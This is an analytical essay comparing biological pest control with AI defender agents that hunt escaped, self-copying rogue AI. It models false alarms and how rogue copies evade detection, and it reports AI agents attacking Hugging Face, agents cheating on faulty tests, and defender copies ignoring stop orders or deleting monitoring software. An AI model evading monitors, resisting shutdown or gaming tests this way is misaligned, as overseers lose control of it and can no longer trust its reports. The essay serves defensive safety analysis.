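Biological control of weeds has a milder version of this problem. The moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* helped control *Opuntia stricta* in Australia, where the cactus is a weed. The moth also reached Florida, where the same cactus is native and people didn't want it eaten. Researchers there found damage on up to 90% of the *Opuntia stricta* plants they studied, and 15% of the plants they monitored died.

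A defender could look for four kinds of evidence. The simplest is a file signature, such as a file name, a distinctive phrase, or a hash, which is a short number computed from a file's contents. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so a match is strong evidence of that exact file. But changing one character produces a different hash, and an agent made of text files may change them whenever it adds to its notes. A distinctive phrase survives small edits, but it would also match a copy saved by a security researcher for study.

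The defender could instead identify the model, either by comparing weights or by checking how the model answers test questions. This would work well for a stolen model that its developer had never released, because any copy outside the developer's machines would be suspect. The Qwen copies that spread between servers in Palisade's experiment, however, had the same weights that anyone can download, so this method would work badly for open-weight models like these. It would also work badly for agents made of text files, since the model that does their reasoning may serve millions of lawful agents too.

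In weed control, 76% of non-target attacks were on plants in the target weed's own family. Suckling and Sforza therefore suggest choosing target weeds that have few relatives among the plants people value. By that standard, a popular open-weight model is about the worst target, because many people lawfully run copies of the same model.

Investigators could use ancestry to tell identical copies apart. If they knew where an escape began and had records of each later copy, they could remove the descendants and leave other copies of the same model alone. But the records would be on many machines, some under the rogue AI's control. Ancestry is also unclear for agents made of text files, since these can merge and split. If a lawful agent copies two useful paragraphs from a rogue agent's files, it becomes partly a descendant of the rogue agent. Someone would have to decide, without a ready answer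 from biology, how much shared text justifies removal.

Only its behavior could reveal a rogue AI that nobody has seen before. The most obvious sign is an agent copying itself to a new server, but companies also routinely copy agents when they need more capacity. To tell the difference, a defender has to know whether somebody with authority over the agent approved the copy. That approval may be in a company's records or may have been given aloud in a meeting, and a defender watching network traffic wouldn't see it in either case. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that it may become very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

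Some of these difficulties would disappear if lawful agents could prove who they were. In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose giving each agent an identity credential tied to the hardware it runs on. A defender could then concentrate on agents without one. But many lawful agents would also lack credentials, especially if most organizations already have agents running without official approval, as Blycha and colleagues believe. A defender should therefore investigate an agent that has no credential before deciding whether to delete it.

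### False alarms when rogue agents are rare

Even a very accurate defender can be wrong about a large share of the agents it flags if rogue agents are rare. Suppose there are 10 million lawful agents and 10,000 rogue ones. A defender examines them all, detects 99% of the rogue agents, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the lawful ones. If it removes every agent it flags, it removes 9,900 rogue agents and 10,000 lawful ones, so just over half of its removals are wrong.

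| False-alarm rate | Lawful agents removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1% |

More generally, let *L* be the number of lawful agents, *R* the number of rogue ones, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of removals that are wrong is *fL*/(*fL* + *dR*). To keep that share at or below *w*, *f* must be at most *w*/(1 − *w*) × *dR*/*L*. In this example, limiting wrong removals to one in ten requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.011%, and limiting them to one in a hundred requires about 0.001%, or one lawful agent in 100,000.

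The acceptable rate depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Losing 10,000 lawful agents, or 0.1% of them, might be reasonable if the rogue agents were about to cause a catastrophe, but not if they were mostly sending spam. For most situations short of a catastrophe, 0.01% looks like the highest rate a defender could justify for permanent removal, and a lower rate would be better if any lawful agents ran hospital equipment or power stations.

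Shen and colleagues propose measuring the share of harmless behaviors that a defense blocks. They call this the "autoimmunity rate", after diseases in which the immune system attacks the body, and suggest a typical limit of 1% to 5%. The limit is meant for a defense built into each agent, which they have not yet tested. That defense would usually block a single action, which the agent might be able to try again. The same limit is much too loose for a hunter.

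False alarms also add up quickly when a defense checks every action. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a lawful agent has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in its first 100 actions. A hunter that deleted agents at the first alarm would soon delete most of the lawful ones.

Mistakes also make up a larger share of removals as rogue agents become rarer. After one pass in the example, only 100 rogue agents remain. If the defender makes a second pass with the same error rates, it removes 99 of them and nearly 10,000 more lawful agents, so 99% of its removals are wrong. This assumes that its errors on the two passes are unrelated. If it tends to misjudge the same kinds of agent each time, it will wrongly remove fewer lawful agents on the second pass, but it will also miss more of the remaining rogue ones. Either way, a false-alarm rate that was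 tolerable at the height of an outbreak may be much too high near the end.

An average rate can also hide concentrated harm. Suppose 10,000 customers use a scheduling product whose agents copy themselves to new servers when demand rises. A defender that deleted all those agents and made no other mistakes would still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The weevil similarly left nearly all plant species alone but harmed the few it attacked, including Platte thistle.

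Developers might not discover such a problem in advance. Nearly all the unpredicted attacks in weed control were on plants that nobody had tested, so a false-alarm rate measured on a developer's own collection of lawful agents would probably be too low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, a developer would also have to test about 300,000 representative lawful agents without a single false alarm.

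### Confirmation by hosts

A defender could remove far fewer lawful agents by mistake if it asked the company hosting each agent to confirm the removal first. Hosts know who rented a server and how they paid, and they can contact the customer. Suppose in the example that hosts confirm 95% of the rogue agents the defender reports, and wrongly confirm 1% of the lawful ones. The defender then removes 9,405 rogue agents and 100 lawful ones, so only about 1% of its removals are wrong. Without confirmation, it would need a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower to do as well.

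The drawback is that 595 rogue agents survive instead of 100. The hosts must also check 19,900 reports, which at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Rogue agents could keep copying themselves in the meantime, so the hosts could pause each reported agent until someone had checked it. About 10,000 lawful agents would then stop working for a while, but nearly all would start again. On Suckling and Sforza's scale, this would reduce the harm from major to minor, although even a short pause could be dangerous when an agent is doing urgent work.

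Confirmation by the host helps only if the host uses different evidence than the defender does. If both judge an agent by the same pattern of network traffic, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the host will approve most of the wrongful removals.

Many neglected machines have no host who will answer. A defender might need less confirmation there if rogue agents make up a larger share of the agents running. Suppose half of the 10,000 rogue agents are on machines where nobody responds, along with only 100,000 of the lawful ones. With its original error rates, the defender would remove 4,950 rogue agents and about 100 lawful ones, so 2% of its removals would be wrong. If a million lawful agents were running there, 17% would be wrong. Nobody knows which number of lawful agents is closer to the truth, because agents that their owners have forgotten are hard to count.

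A defender could ask a machine's owner for confirmation before acting, and act alone only if nobody answers. But a rogue AI that controlled the machine, or the owner's email account, could answer the request and vouch for itself.

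## How targets adapt to what hunts them

The copies that a defender misses keep multiplying, so whatever saved them tends to become more common. Resistance is a change in the target population, inherited or learned, that makes a defender less effective. It is a familiar problem with pesticides. In China, a moth whose caterpillars bore into rice stems had become resistant to almost every available pesticide before farmers got a new one, chlorantraniliprole. The moth then became resistant to that too, and control failed across the country (Madgwick, Slater and Kanitz, 2025, *The Evolution of Pesticide Resistance*).

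Resistance to living enemies seems to be much rarer. In *Is resistance futile?*, McGowan and Boulton (2025) say they know of only a handful of reports of resistance to insects released as control organisms. This is encouraging for the release of AI defenders only if resistance is rare for reasons that also apply to software.

### Why resistance to living enemies is rare

Holt and Hochberg (1997), in *When is biological control evolutionarily stable (or is it)?*, suggested five possible reasons why pests might not evolve lasting resistance to the enemies released against them. A pest may lack the genetic variation it needs, or genetic constraints may keep resistance from spreading. Selection for resistance may be weak, or it may vary over time. The enemy may also evolve, so that a pest's new defense soon stops working.

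An enemy can hold down a pest population while selecting only weakly for resistance, because many of the survivors were somewhere the enemy didn't reach. Suppose half of the pests live in such a refuge and wasps kill 90% of the rest. An ordinary pest then has a 55% chance of surviving, so even a fully resistant pest is less than twice as likely to survive. Without the refuge, it would be ten times as likely. The wasps can still stop the population from growing, as long as each survivor leaves no more than 1.8 offspring.

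Living enemies are also harder to defeat with a single change. A chemical usually acts on one kind of molecule in the pest, so a change in one or a few genes may be enough for resistance. Mangan, Bussière and colleagues (2023) explain in *Increasing ecological heterogeneity can constrain biopesticide resistance evolution* that resistance to a living enemy tends to require many genes, each with a small effect. Farmers spray the living bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, on crops, and they also grow crops genetically engineered to make its insecticidal proteins. Insects have become resistant to the proteins more often than to the living bacterium.

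Resistance can also reduce reproduction. McGowan and Boulton exposed young whiteflies, a greenhouse pest, to a parasitoid wasp that growers release against them. About 30% survived, but survival ranged from none in some families to 60% in others, and part of this variation was heritable. The survivors later laid 21 eggs each over four days, compared with 37 for whiteflies never exposed to the wasp, and fewer of their eggs hatched, so they produced about a third as many young. Because whiteflies killed by the wasp leave no young at all, this reduction would slow the spread of resistance rather than prevent it.

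Some of this protection disappears when people mass-produce the control organism because, as Mangan and colleagues point out, one grown from laboratory stock can't evolve in response to pests in the field. European apple growers began using a virus against the codling moth in the early 1990s. By the mid-2000s the moth had developed resistance, and the growers needed products with new strains of the virus. Resistance to other control organisms may also be more common than reported, because few programs keep checking for it long after a release.

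### The Argentine stem weevil

The clearest field example of a biological control losing effectiveness comes from New Zealand. The Argentine stem weevil, a pest of pasture grasses, was costing the country NZ$74–251 million a year by the 1980s. In 1991, researchers introduced a parasitoid wasp from South America that lays its eggs in adult weevils. At its peak in the early years, the wasp parasitized 80–90% of them.

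Tomasetto, Tylianakis and colleagues (2017), in *Intensified agriculture favors evolved resistance to biological control*, assembled 21 years of records from 196 sites, based on dissections of about 11,000 weevils. The parasitism rate had fallen by 44%. At each location, the decline began about seven years (14 weevil generations) after the wasps' release and leveled off after about 12 years. Release years differed between regions, so a single bad season could not explain this pattern. Local climate, elevation and the number of wasps released did not explain it either.

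Tomasetto and colleagues think a few resistant weevils were already present in most places and became common once the wasps had killed the others. The records showed no sign of resistance spreading outward from one place, as it probably would have if it had come from a new mutation.

New Zealand's pastures lacked most of the protections that Holt and Hochberg describe. Much of the intensively managed land grows mainly one species of grass, which leaves weevils few refuges, and other predators have little effect on them. The weevils were also better able to evolve than the wasps, because they reproduce sexually, which produces new combinations of genes in every generation. The wasps are all female, clone themselves, and descend from only 132 individuals. Goldson, Tomasetto and Popay (2014) had already warned that very successful control can cause its own failure by putting such strong selection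 on the pest.

The weevils seem to have changed their behavior. Shields and colleagues (2022), in *Behaviour drives contemporary evolution in a failing insect-parasitoid importation biological control programme*, found that parasitism had fallen from 70% to 14% at a site in the warm north, where the wasps are most active. At a cool southern site, it had stayed low throughout. The researchers then put weevils from each region on ryegrass plants, with or without a wasp. Feeding exposes the part of a weevil's body that the wasp attacks. In one observation period, 32% of the northern weevils fed when no wasp was present and 11% when one was. The wasp's presence barely affected the southern weevils' feeding in that period, but reduced it in a later one.

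The genetic evidence is weaker. Inwood, Harrop and colleagues (2024) compared gene activity in northern and southern weevils in *Immune system modulation & virus transmission during parasitism identified by multi-species transcriptomics* and found no clear mechanism for the decline. They still describe evolved resistance as a hypothesis, though the timing and the behavior support it.

*Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems* (Casanovas, Goldson and Tylianakis, 2018) tested the explanation with a mathematical model. The weevils eventually became resistant unless the wasps had considerably more genetic variation than they did. Clonal wasps reproduced faster, but this did little to make up for a lack of variation. The model also fitted field data on another New Zealand pest, the lucerne weevil, which a sexually reproducing wasp has kept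 under control. But those data end 12 years after the wasp's release, and the lucerne weevil has only one generation a year. Parasitism of the stem weevil did not begin to decline until the weevil's fourteenth generation, so 12 generations may have been too few to show a similar decline.

Rabbits and the myxoma virus are the best-known case in which both sides changed. The strain Australia released in 1950 killed 99.8% of infected laboratory rabbits, but strains that killed 60–95% soon replaced it, because their victims lived longer and infected more rabbits. Wild rabbits then became resistant, and by the 1990s some strains killed ordinary laboratory rabbits faster than the original had, according to Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*.

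### Targets that can reason

Unlike a weevil, a rogue AI might work out why others like it are dying. Self-copying agents would change through selection, as pests do, but *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that each agent would also look for ways around obstacles it met. The stem weevil took 14 generations to become noticeably harder to parasitize. A copy that worked out how a defender was finding it could change the same day and tell the others, using something like the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

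Unlike an insect, a rogue AI could also study the defender that hunts it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built turned newly published security advisories into attacks, and a rogue AI could use a defender's documentation in the same way. If it captured a working defender, it could test changes to itself on its own machine until the defender no longer recognized it.

Refuges would still weaken selection, because copies on machines that a defender never reaches survive whether or not they hide well. But a copy that can reason might move to such a machine deliberately, much as the northern weevils appear to avoid the wasp by staying off the grass.

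Copies that hide by renting fewer servers or sending less traffic would probably also spread more slowly. If hidden copies leave fewer than one successor each on average, their population shrinks even if the defender never finds them. Monitoring may therefore be worthwhile even when it catches few copies, provided that copies can avoid it only by spreading very slowly.

The defenders may also have an advantage that the wasps lacked. In New Zealand the wasps were clones, but in an AI outbreak the targets might be. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy may work on nearly all of them. Retraining the model to remove the weakness would take computing power that the copies might not have. An agent made of text files can avoid the weakness more easily by switching to another model.

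Engineers can also update every defender at once, without waiting for the successful ones to breed. But they can correct only the failures they know about, so they learn nothing from an escaped copy that no defender has ever detected. Evolution, by contrast, selects against wasps that fail to find weevils whether or not anyone notices the failures. Updates also have to reach the defenders, which is easy in a data center but may be impossible for self-spreading defenders that have lost contact with their owner.

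### Selection for undetectable copies

A few hidden copies can undo a campaign within weeks. Suppose 1% of 10,000 copies are undetectable, and new copies inherit their parent's ability to hide. Each week the defender removes 90% of the detectable copies, and then the surviving copies double in number. The population falls to about 800 after two weeks, but by the end of the seventh week it exceeds 10,000 again, and almost every copy is undetectable.

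| End of week | Removed that week | Detectable copies | Undetectable copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 8,910 | 1,980 | 200 | 2,180 |
| 2 | 1,782 | 396 | 400 | 796 |
| 3 | 356 | 79 | 800 | 879 |
| 4 | 71 | 16 | 1,600 | 1,616 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 | 3,200 | 3,203 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 6,400 | 6,401 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 12,800 | 12,800 |

The total falls to about 800 in week 2, when half of the copies are undetectable, and passes 10,000 again in week 7. By then the defender is useless, because almost every copy descends from the original 100 undetectable ones.

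The defender's owners could not tell from its records that this was happening. They would see it remove fewer copies every week, as they would if it were succeeding. California has had a similar problem with fruit flies. Officials declared success in all of the several hundred eradication programs, using a legal standard that requires no detections for three fly generations. *From trickle to flood* argues that this standard is looser than the ecological requirements for eradication, and that the flies' invasion of the state has been largely hidden.

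The result is much worse if copies share how to hide. If a quarter of them learn how before the campaign begins, the total falls only to 6,500 in week 1 and is back above 10,000 in week 2. Recovery takes longer if hiding slows growth. Undetectable copies that grow by 50% a week instead of doubling don't pass 10,000 until week 12.

### Adding a second method

Suppose the defender also uses a second method, independent of the first, that likewise misses 1% of the copies and removes 90% of the others each week. On average, one copy in 10,000 evades both methods. If both run from the start, the total falls to about 240 in week 1 and about 10 in week 3, and doesn't pass 10,000 again until week 14.

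The defender might eliminate the population. If copies vary independently, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 evades both methods, and the last copy would then probably disappear in about a month. The chance is 90% for an outbreak of 1,000 copies but only 2% for one of 40,000. A population that doubles every week grows from 10,000 to 40,000 in two weeks, which is a good reason to prepare several methods before an escape.

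This depends on the two methods missing different copies. If half of the copies that evade one also evade the other, 50 copies evade both, and the total passes 10,000 in week 8, only a week later than with one method. Two methods that both analyze network traffic might overlap this much. A method that checks payments and one that compares model weights might overlap less.

The second method is also less effective if it starts late. Owners who wait for the first method to fail will face 12,800 copies in week 7. The first method can detect none of them, and about 128 already evade the second as well. The rest have had more time to find a way around the second method. By then, copies that evade only the first method have accumulated about 25,000 copy-weeks, where a copy-week is one copy running for one week. If both methods run from the start, copies that evade only one of them accumulate about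 50 copy-weeks.

Corn growers in the United States have had this problem with rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat corn roots. *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm* describes how the beetle became resistant to one Bt protein and then to another. Growers also planted corn that combined Bt proteins with a newer trait that works differently. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) analyzes 12 field studies and finds that this corn suffered more root damage where rootworms already resisted the Bt proteins. The beetles showed no strong sign of resistance to the newer trait, but it had to provide most of the protection because the Bt proteins had become less effective.

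### Campaigns that stop early or miss some machines

An unfinished campaign can leave its owners worse off. If the defender in the first example stops at the end of week 2, when the population is smallest, it passes 10,000 again in week 6. By then, about half of the copies are undetectable, compared with 1% at the start. A second campaign using the same method would not reduce the population even briefly. In its first week, the total would rise from about 12,700 to 14,000.

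If a campaign never reaches some machines, even detectable copies survive there and can spread back to machines the defender has cleared. Harvey-Samuel, Ant and Alphey (2017), in *Towards the genetic control of invasive species*, describe trials in the Cayman Islands and Brazil that released male mosquitoes carrying a gene that kills their offspring. The releases reduced the local populations by 85% and 95%, but could not have eliminated them, because mosquitoes could still fly in from nearby untreated areas.

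Returning copies are partly good news, because the defender can still detect them. Managers of Bt crops leave refuges without the toxin so that resistant insects mate with susceptible ones. AI copies can reproduce without mating, so a refuge would dilute resistance among them but not breed it out.

Whether a refuge is acceptable therefore depends on the goal. Owners who only want to keep an escaped population small might accept a refuge if it kept their defender useful for longer. Those who want to eliminate the population cannot accept one, and they would need either several methods from the start or frequent updates.

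### Updates that widen the target

Frequent updates conflict with specificity, because a defender that can change its definition of the target can also widen it. The rogue copies that survive a defender tend to be those that look most like lawful agents, so an update that catches them has to classify more lawful-looking agents as rogue. The defender may then remove more lawful agents by mistake, even if every update is a reasonable response to copies it missed.

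Defenders can adapt to a target without becoming better at attacking in general. Some aphids carry bacteria that protect them from parasitoid wasps. In the experiments in *Prior adaptation of parasitoids improves biological control of symbiont-protected pests*, wasps became much better at parasitizing such aphids within four to ten generations. In one wasp species, the improvement worked only against aphids carrying the strain of bacteria that the wasps had evolved with.

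Engineers could try to keep each update narrow by adding one specific sign of the copies the defender had missed. But they could not safely delete old signs, because dormant copies of an earlier type might restart, so the list would keep growing. If the list had 20 signs, and each wrongly flagged a different 0.001% of lawful agents, the defender would wrongly flag 0.02% of them. That rate is twice the highest that seems justifiable for permanent removal in most situations, and it would mean 2,000 false alarms among 10 million lawful agents.

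A defender that updates itself could widen its target faster than one updated by people. If it treats everything it has removed as an example of a rogue AI, then removing a harmless program by mistake will train it to remove similar ones. A rogue AI could exploit this by imitating a popular product until the defender began removing the product too. If the defender also spreads itself, each copy might learn a different definition of the target.

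One compromise is to let the defender change how it enters machines and removes copies, but require its owner's approval before it changes what counts as a target. The owner could first test each new definition on lawful agents. This would work better against copies that resist removal than against copies that hide, because finding hidden copies may require a new definition, and in the example above they double every week during the test.

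## How a defender could become an invader

Updates that widen a defender's target can do harm during the hunt. A self-spreading defender might also continue after people no longer want it, or reach places where they never wanted it. Organisms released to control pests have done both. The most notorious is the cane toad, which Australia's sugar industry imported in 1935 to eat beetles. It is a poor guide to modern programs because it eats almost anything and nobody had tested it. Three insects are more informative because each was good at the job it was released to do.

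### Tamarisk beetles in the American Southwest

Tamarisk, a shrub from Eurasia and North Africa, has taken over riverbanks in the western United States and northern Mexico. It covers at least 360,000 hectares, according to *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles* (Stahlke, Bitume and colleagues, 2021). In 2001, a federal program began releasing the northern tamarisk beetle, *Diorhabda carinulata*, which eats its leaves and can strip whole stands.

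The main worry was the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered songbird that often nests in tamarisk. When the government approved wider releases in 2005, it required them to be at least 200 miles from the bird's territory. There also seemed to be a natural barrier, because the beetles failed to establish south of the 38th parallel. They become dormant when the days shorten to a certain length. Summer days are shorter in the south, so the beetles there probably became dormant too early and used up their fat before winter ended.

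Neither barrier lasted. In 2006, county agents introduced the beetles to St. George, Utah, where flycatchers nest along the Virgin River, according to Cal-IPC (2017), an organization concerned with invasive plants in California. The beetles also evolved. Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012), in *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion*, found that seven years after the first releases, the beetles needed shorter days to go dormant. At one site, this change was associated with 16 more days of breeding.

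In *Adaptation at the edge*, Clark, Bean and colleagues (2026) compared beetles from four original release sites with beetles from four sites at the southern edge of their range. Under the day length of late July in Utah, 64% of females from the release sites became dormant, compared with 11% of those from the southern edge. The southern populations varied a good deal, and some still seemed better suited to the north.

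In 2009, the beetles stripped the trees at St. George during the peak of the flycatchers' breeding season, which exposed nests to predators and harsh weather. Edwards and Woodhouse (2025) report in *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Monitoring, May-August 2025* that only 13% of nests produced young, compared with 70% the year before. The Utah figures provide some evidence that defoliation makes nests fail, which Suckling and Sforza had not found in their 2014 review. But usually only 3 to 11 pairs breed there, so a few nests can change the percentage a lot. In most later years, the beetles stripped the trees after the birds had finished breeding.

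The US Department of Agriculture ended the program in 13 states in June 2010 and canceled all permits to release the beetles or move them between states. *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar* (Dowdy, 2010) cited concerns about the flycatcher's habitat and warned of fines of up to $250,000 for moving beetles without permission. According to High Country News, the decision was partly a response to a lawsuit by conservation groups.

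The order could stop people from moving beetles, but the beetles kept spreading. They have reached most of the rivers in the upper Colorado basin and the main stem of the lower Colorado in Arizona, according to USGS's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Habitat Viewer*. Mahoney, Stein and colleagues reported heavy defoliation near Safford, Arizona, about 350 miles south of the 38th parallel. In 2013, conservation groups sued again, seeking to make the government plan and pay for native willows and cottonwoods to replace the tamarisk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit filed to protect endangered southwestern willow flycatcher*.

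The flycatchers at St. George held 13 territories in 2025, the most since 2014, and 11 of their 12 nests were in habitat dominated by native plants. At one of the two sites where they bred, workers had removed some tamarisk and planted willows between 2011 and 2013. People could limit the harm by restoring habitat, even though they could not recall the beetles.

The beetles harmed the flycatcher by eating the plant they were meant to eat. A defender that attacks only its target could likewise still harm people who have come to depend on that target. If an escaped AI had been running a service with real customers, for example, removing only the rogue copies would still cut those customers off.

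### The harlequin ladybird and the cactus moth

The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, comes from central and eastern Asia. It was popular with growers in North America and Europe because it eats aphids. By 1988, it was living wild in North America, where it quickly became the dominant ladybird in many habitats. Suppliers nevertheless began selling it in Europe in 1995, and four years later people found a wild population in Germany, according to *Long Term Monitoring in Switzerland Reveals That Adalia bipunctata Strongly Declines*.

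Harlequins compete with native ladybirds and eat their eggs and larvae. In the Swiss monitoring, one native species, the two-spot ladybird, declined strongly as harlequins spread. Harlequins also gather in buildings in autumn, and they can taint wine when winemakers crush them with the grapes.

The harlequin ladybird reached Britain in 2004, although nobody had deliberately introduced it there, according to *Ten years of invasion*. *From effective biocontrol agent to successful invader* (Camacho-Cervantes, Ortega-Iturriaga and del-Val, 2017) reports that by 2017 it had established itself in at least 59 countries outside its native range. Genetic evidence in *The genome sequence of the harlequin ladybird, Harmonia axyridis (Pallas, 1773)* traces the invasions of Europe, South America and South Africa to the population in eastern North America. A self-spreading AI defender released by one country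 could likewise reach countries that had refused to take part, and much faster.

The cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* now eats native prickly pears in Florida, but it worked very well as a control organism elsewhere. Australia imported it from Argentina in 1926, and it cleared about 25 million hectares of invasive prickly pear, according to *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*. Cacti are native only to the Americas, and *Global Actions for Managing Cactus Invasions* found no recorded harm to non-target plants from cactus-eating control organisms outside the Americas.

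In 1957, people released the cactus moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis to reduce native and introduced cacti for the benefit of cattle owners. It turned up in Florida in 1989 and has since spread to Texas and North Carolina, according to *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum*. *Local dispersal pathways during the invasion of the cactus moth* (Andraca-Gómez, Lombaert and colleagues, 2020) describes its spread from the Caribbean as uncontrolled.

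Mexico has a prickly pear industry worth more than $100 million a year. When the moth reached two Mexican islands in 2006 and 2007, the government acted quickly and eradicated it, using traps, sterile moths and the removal of cacti. The moth remains on the US mainland, and researchers are studying a second control organism, a parasitoid wasp, that might control it.

The moth became a pest without changing its diet, when it reached a place where people valued the plants it ate. An AI defender could become harmful in the same way if it treated all self-copying agents as rogue. That rule might work well inside a company that bans such agents, but the defender would do serious damage if it spread to a company that relied on them.

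### New targets when the old ones run out

A defender that had removed most of the rogue AIs might begin to attack other programs. This could happen if something pushed it to keep removing programs and it either had a definition of the target loose enough to cover them or could change that definition. The harlequin ladybird met both conditions from the start, because it has to eat and can eat many kinds of insect.

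The record of specialized control organisms is more reassuring. Stahlke and colleagues write that nobody has documented a control organism evolving a different range of species on which it can complete its development. The tamarisk beetles changed the timing of their dormancy within seven years, but they still need tamarisk. In biological control, then, harm to new targets has come mostly from organisms whose diet was already too broad for the places they reached.

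This reassurance may not carry over to AI defenders, since editing the definition of a target is much easier than evolving a new digestive system. The pressure to find new targets could come from how owners measure success. If they count removals, a defender with no rogue AIs left to find cannot complete its task honestly. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position before they attacked Hugging Face, because some of their hacking tasks had no solution. They were not hunting anything, so this is only indirect evidence that a defender would invent targets. But it is a good reason to let a defender report finding nothing, and to count that as a success.

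### Holding on to computing power

A defender could also become an invader by keeping the machines it had entered. This would require that it controlled the machines itself, that it had some use for them, and that nobody else could take them back.

Self-spreading defenders could easily meet these conditions. Digital vermin would work by occupying machines, so they would hold computing power even if nothing went wrong. A hunter would also have a sensible reason to stay on a machine, because a rogue AI might return after the hunter left, as Blaster returned to computers that people had cleaned. A hunter told to keep machines free of rogue AIs might interpret this as an instruction to guard them forever.

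Hajime is a precedent in simpler software, since it stayed on people's devices partly by keeping Mirai out. For AI agents, the argument is more theoretical. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents deployed for long periods can accumulate resources and information, and that on the open internet no central party can enforce a shutdown across different organizations' agents. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet seen agents capture shared infrastructure at scale.

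A stationary defender is less of a concern here, but it could still hold resources outside its owner's hardware, such as accounts or stolen keys it took from a rogue AI.

### Selection for copies that keep going

Copies of a defender might also drift toward persistence without anyone intending it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on nonliving things, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. Hendrycks argued that competing AI systems will probably meet these conditions, and that selection will tend to favor selfish systems, which spread at the expense of others. Much of his argument concerns selection by people, such as companies and armies choosing which systems to use, but selection among self-spreading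 defenders could happen through copying alone.

This argument fits the comparison with leukemia and lymphoma made in the March 2026 exchange about an immune system for the internet. In these diseases, immune cells or their precursors acquire mutations that let them keep multiplying when healthy cells would stop.

Selection within a population of defenders would favor copies that stopped hunting. With the figures from the earlier example, an idle copy leaves two successors per generation and a hunter leaves 1.6, so the ratio of idle copies to hunters grows by 25% per generation. If one copy in a million starts out idle, idle copies will outnumber hunters after about 62 generations.

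The tamarisk beetles are field evidence that a control organism can evolve to spread faster. Clark, Bitume and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*, raised beetles from the original release sites and from the edge of the range under the same laboratory conditions. Females from the edge laid more eggs and started laying younger. The evidence that edge beetles fly more is weaker, because the difference appeared only under some conditions, mainly in unmated males raised alone.

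The faster beetles still control tamarisk, because they have to eat it to breed, but nothing comparable would keep fast-spreading hunters at their job.

A copy that loses the instruction to stop gains no advantage while its owner still wants the defender to run. But when the owner orders every copy to stop, it keeps running while the others shut down. Suppose each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the instruction, and the defenders copy themselves a million times. The chance that no copying loses it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one copy will ignore the order.

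| Copyings | Chance that at least one loses the stop instruction |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% |

More copies can lack the stop instruction than these odds suggest, because a copy that loses it early passes the loss to many descendants. If one defender and all its descendants copy themselves once per generation, there will be about a million of them after 20 generations. On average, about ten will lack the instruction. The owner would see 99.999% of the population stop, which would look like success, but the ten remaining copies could grow to a million again in 17 generations.

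### When exact copying prevents drift

Unlike an insect, a program can copy itself exactly and check the result. Before a new copy starts, the system can compute a hash of its files and compare it with a value signed by the owner. In the example, an error rate of one in 100 million would reduce the chance of a lost stop instruction to 1%, and a good check would make errors far rarer. Selection can't favor some copies over others if they are all identical.

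This reply is convincing for a simple program with fixed files. Welchia spread widely without any such check, and its copies still appear to have removed themselves when they restarted in 2004. But exact copying also preserves mistakes, so if a fault makes the stop instruction fail on certain machines, every copy will have that fault.

The check also needs somewhere reliable to run. If each defender checks its own successors, a copy that has lost the check won't detect faults in its successors. A rogue AI that captured a defender could also remove the check. In a data center, an owner can enforce the check from outside the defender, but the owner cannot do this on a stranger's machine.

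The reply is weakest for agents that rewrite their own files. An agent made of text files learns by changing them, so it would match the original files only if it had learned nothing. Vermeer also requires digital vermin to modify themselves, which exact copying would prevent. Two defenders made of text files might merge into a combination that nobody had tested. Similarly, the tamarisk program released four related species of beetle, and three of them have since interbred in the wild.

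Even if an owner locks the file that contains the stop instruction, a defender that can edit its other files can still change how it follows that instruction, because the model reads all the files together. For example, a defender might reasonably write itself a note to distrust stop orders because a rogue AI could forge them. A later copy might then ignore a real order, even though the original instruction was intact. Requiring a signature on every order would help, provided the defender still checked signatures and trusted the result.

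### Cheating that spreads among agents

Defenders could also pick up harmful habits from one another without any change to their files. They would have to see one another's work, and at least one would have to find a harmful shortcut that others could use. Suppose a team of defenders shares a log of the machines it has cleaned, and one defender discovers that a machine passes the final check if its monitoring software is missing. If that defender deletes the software and the log records the cleanup as a success, other defenders may start doing the same.

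The best evidence is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests had the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

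In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. The record had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record of only honest work | 4% |
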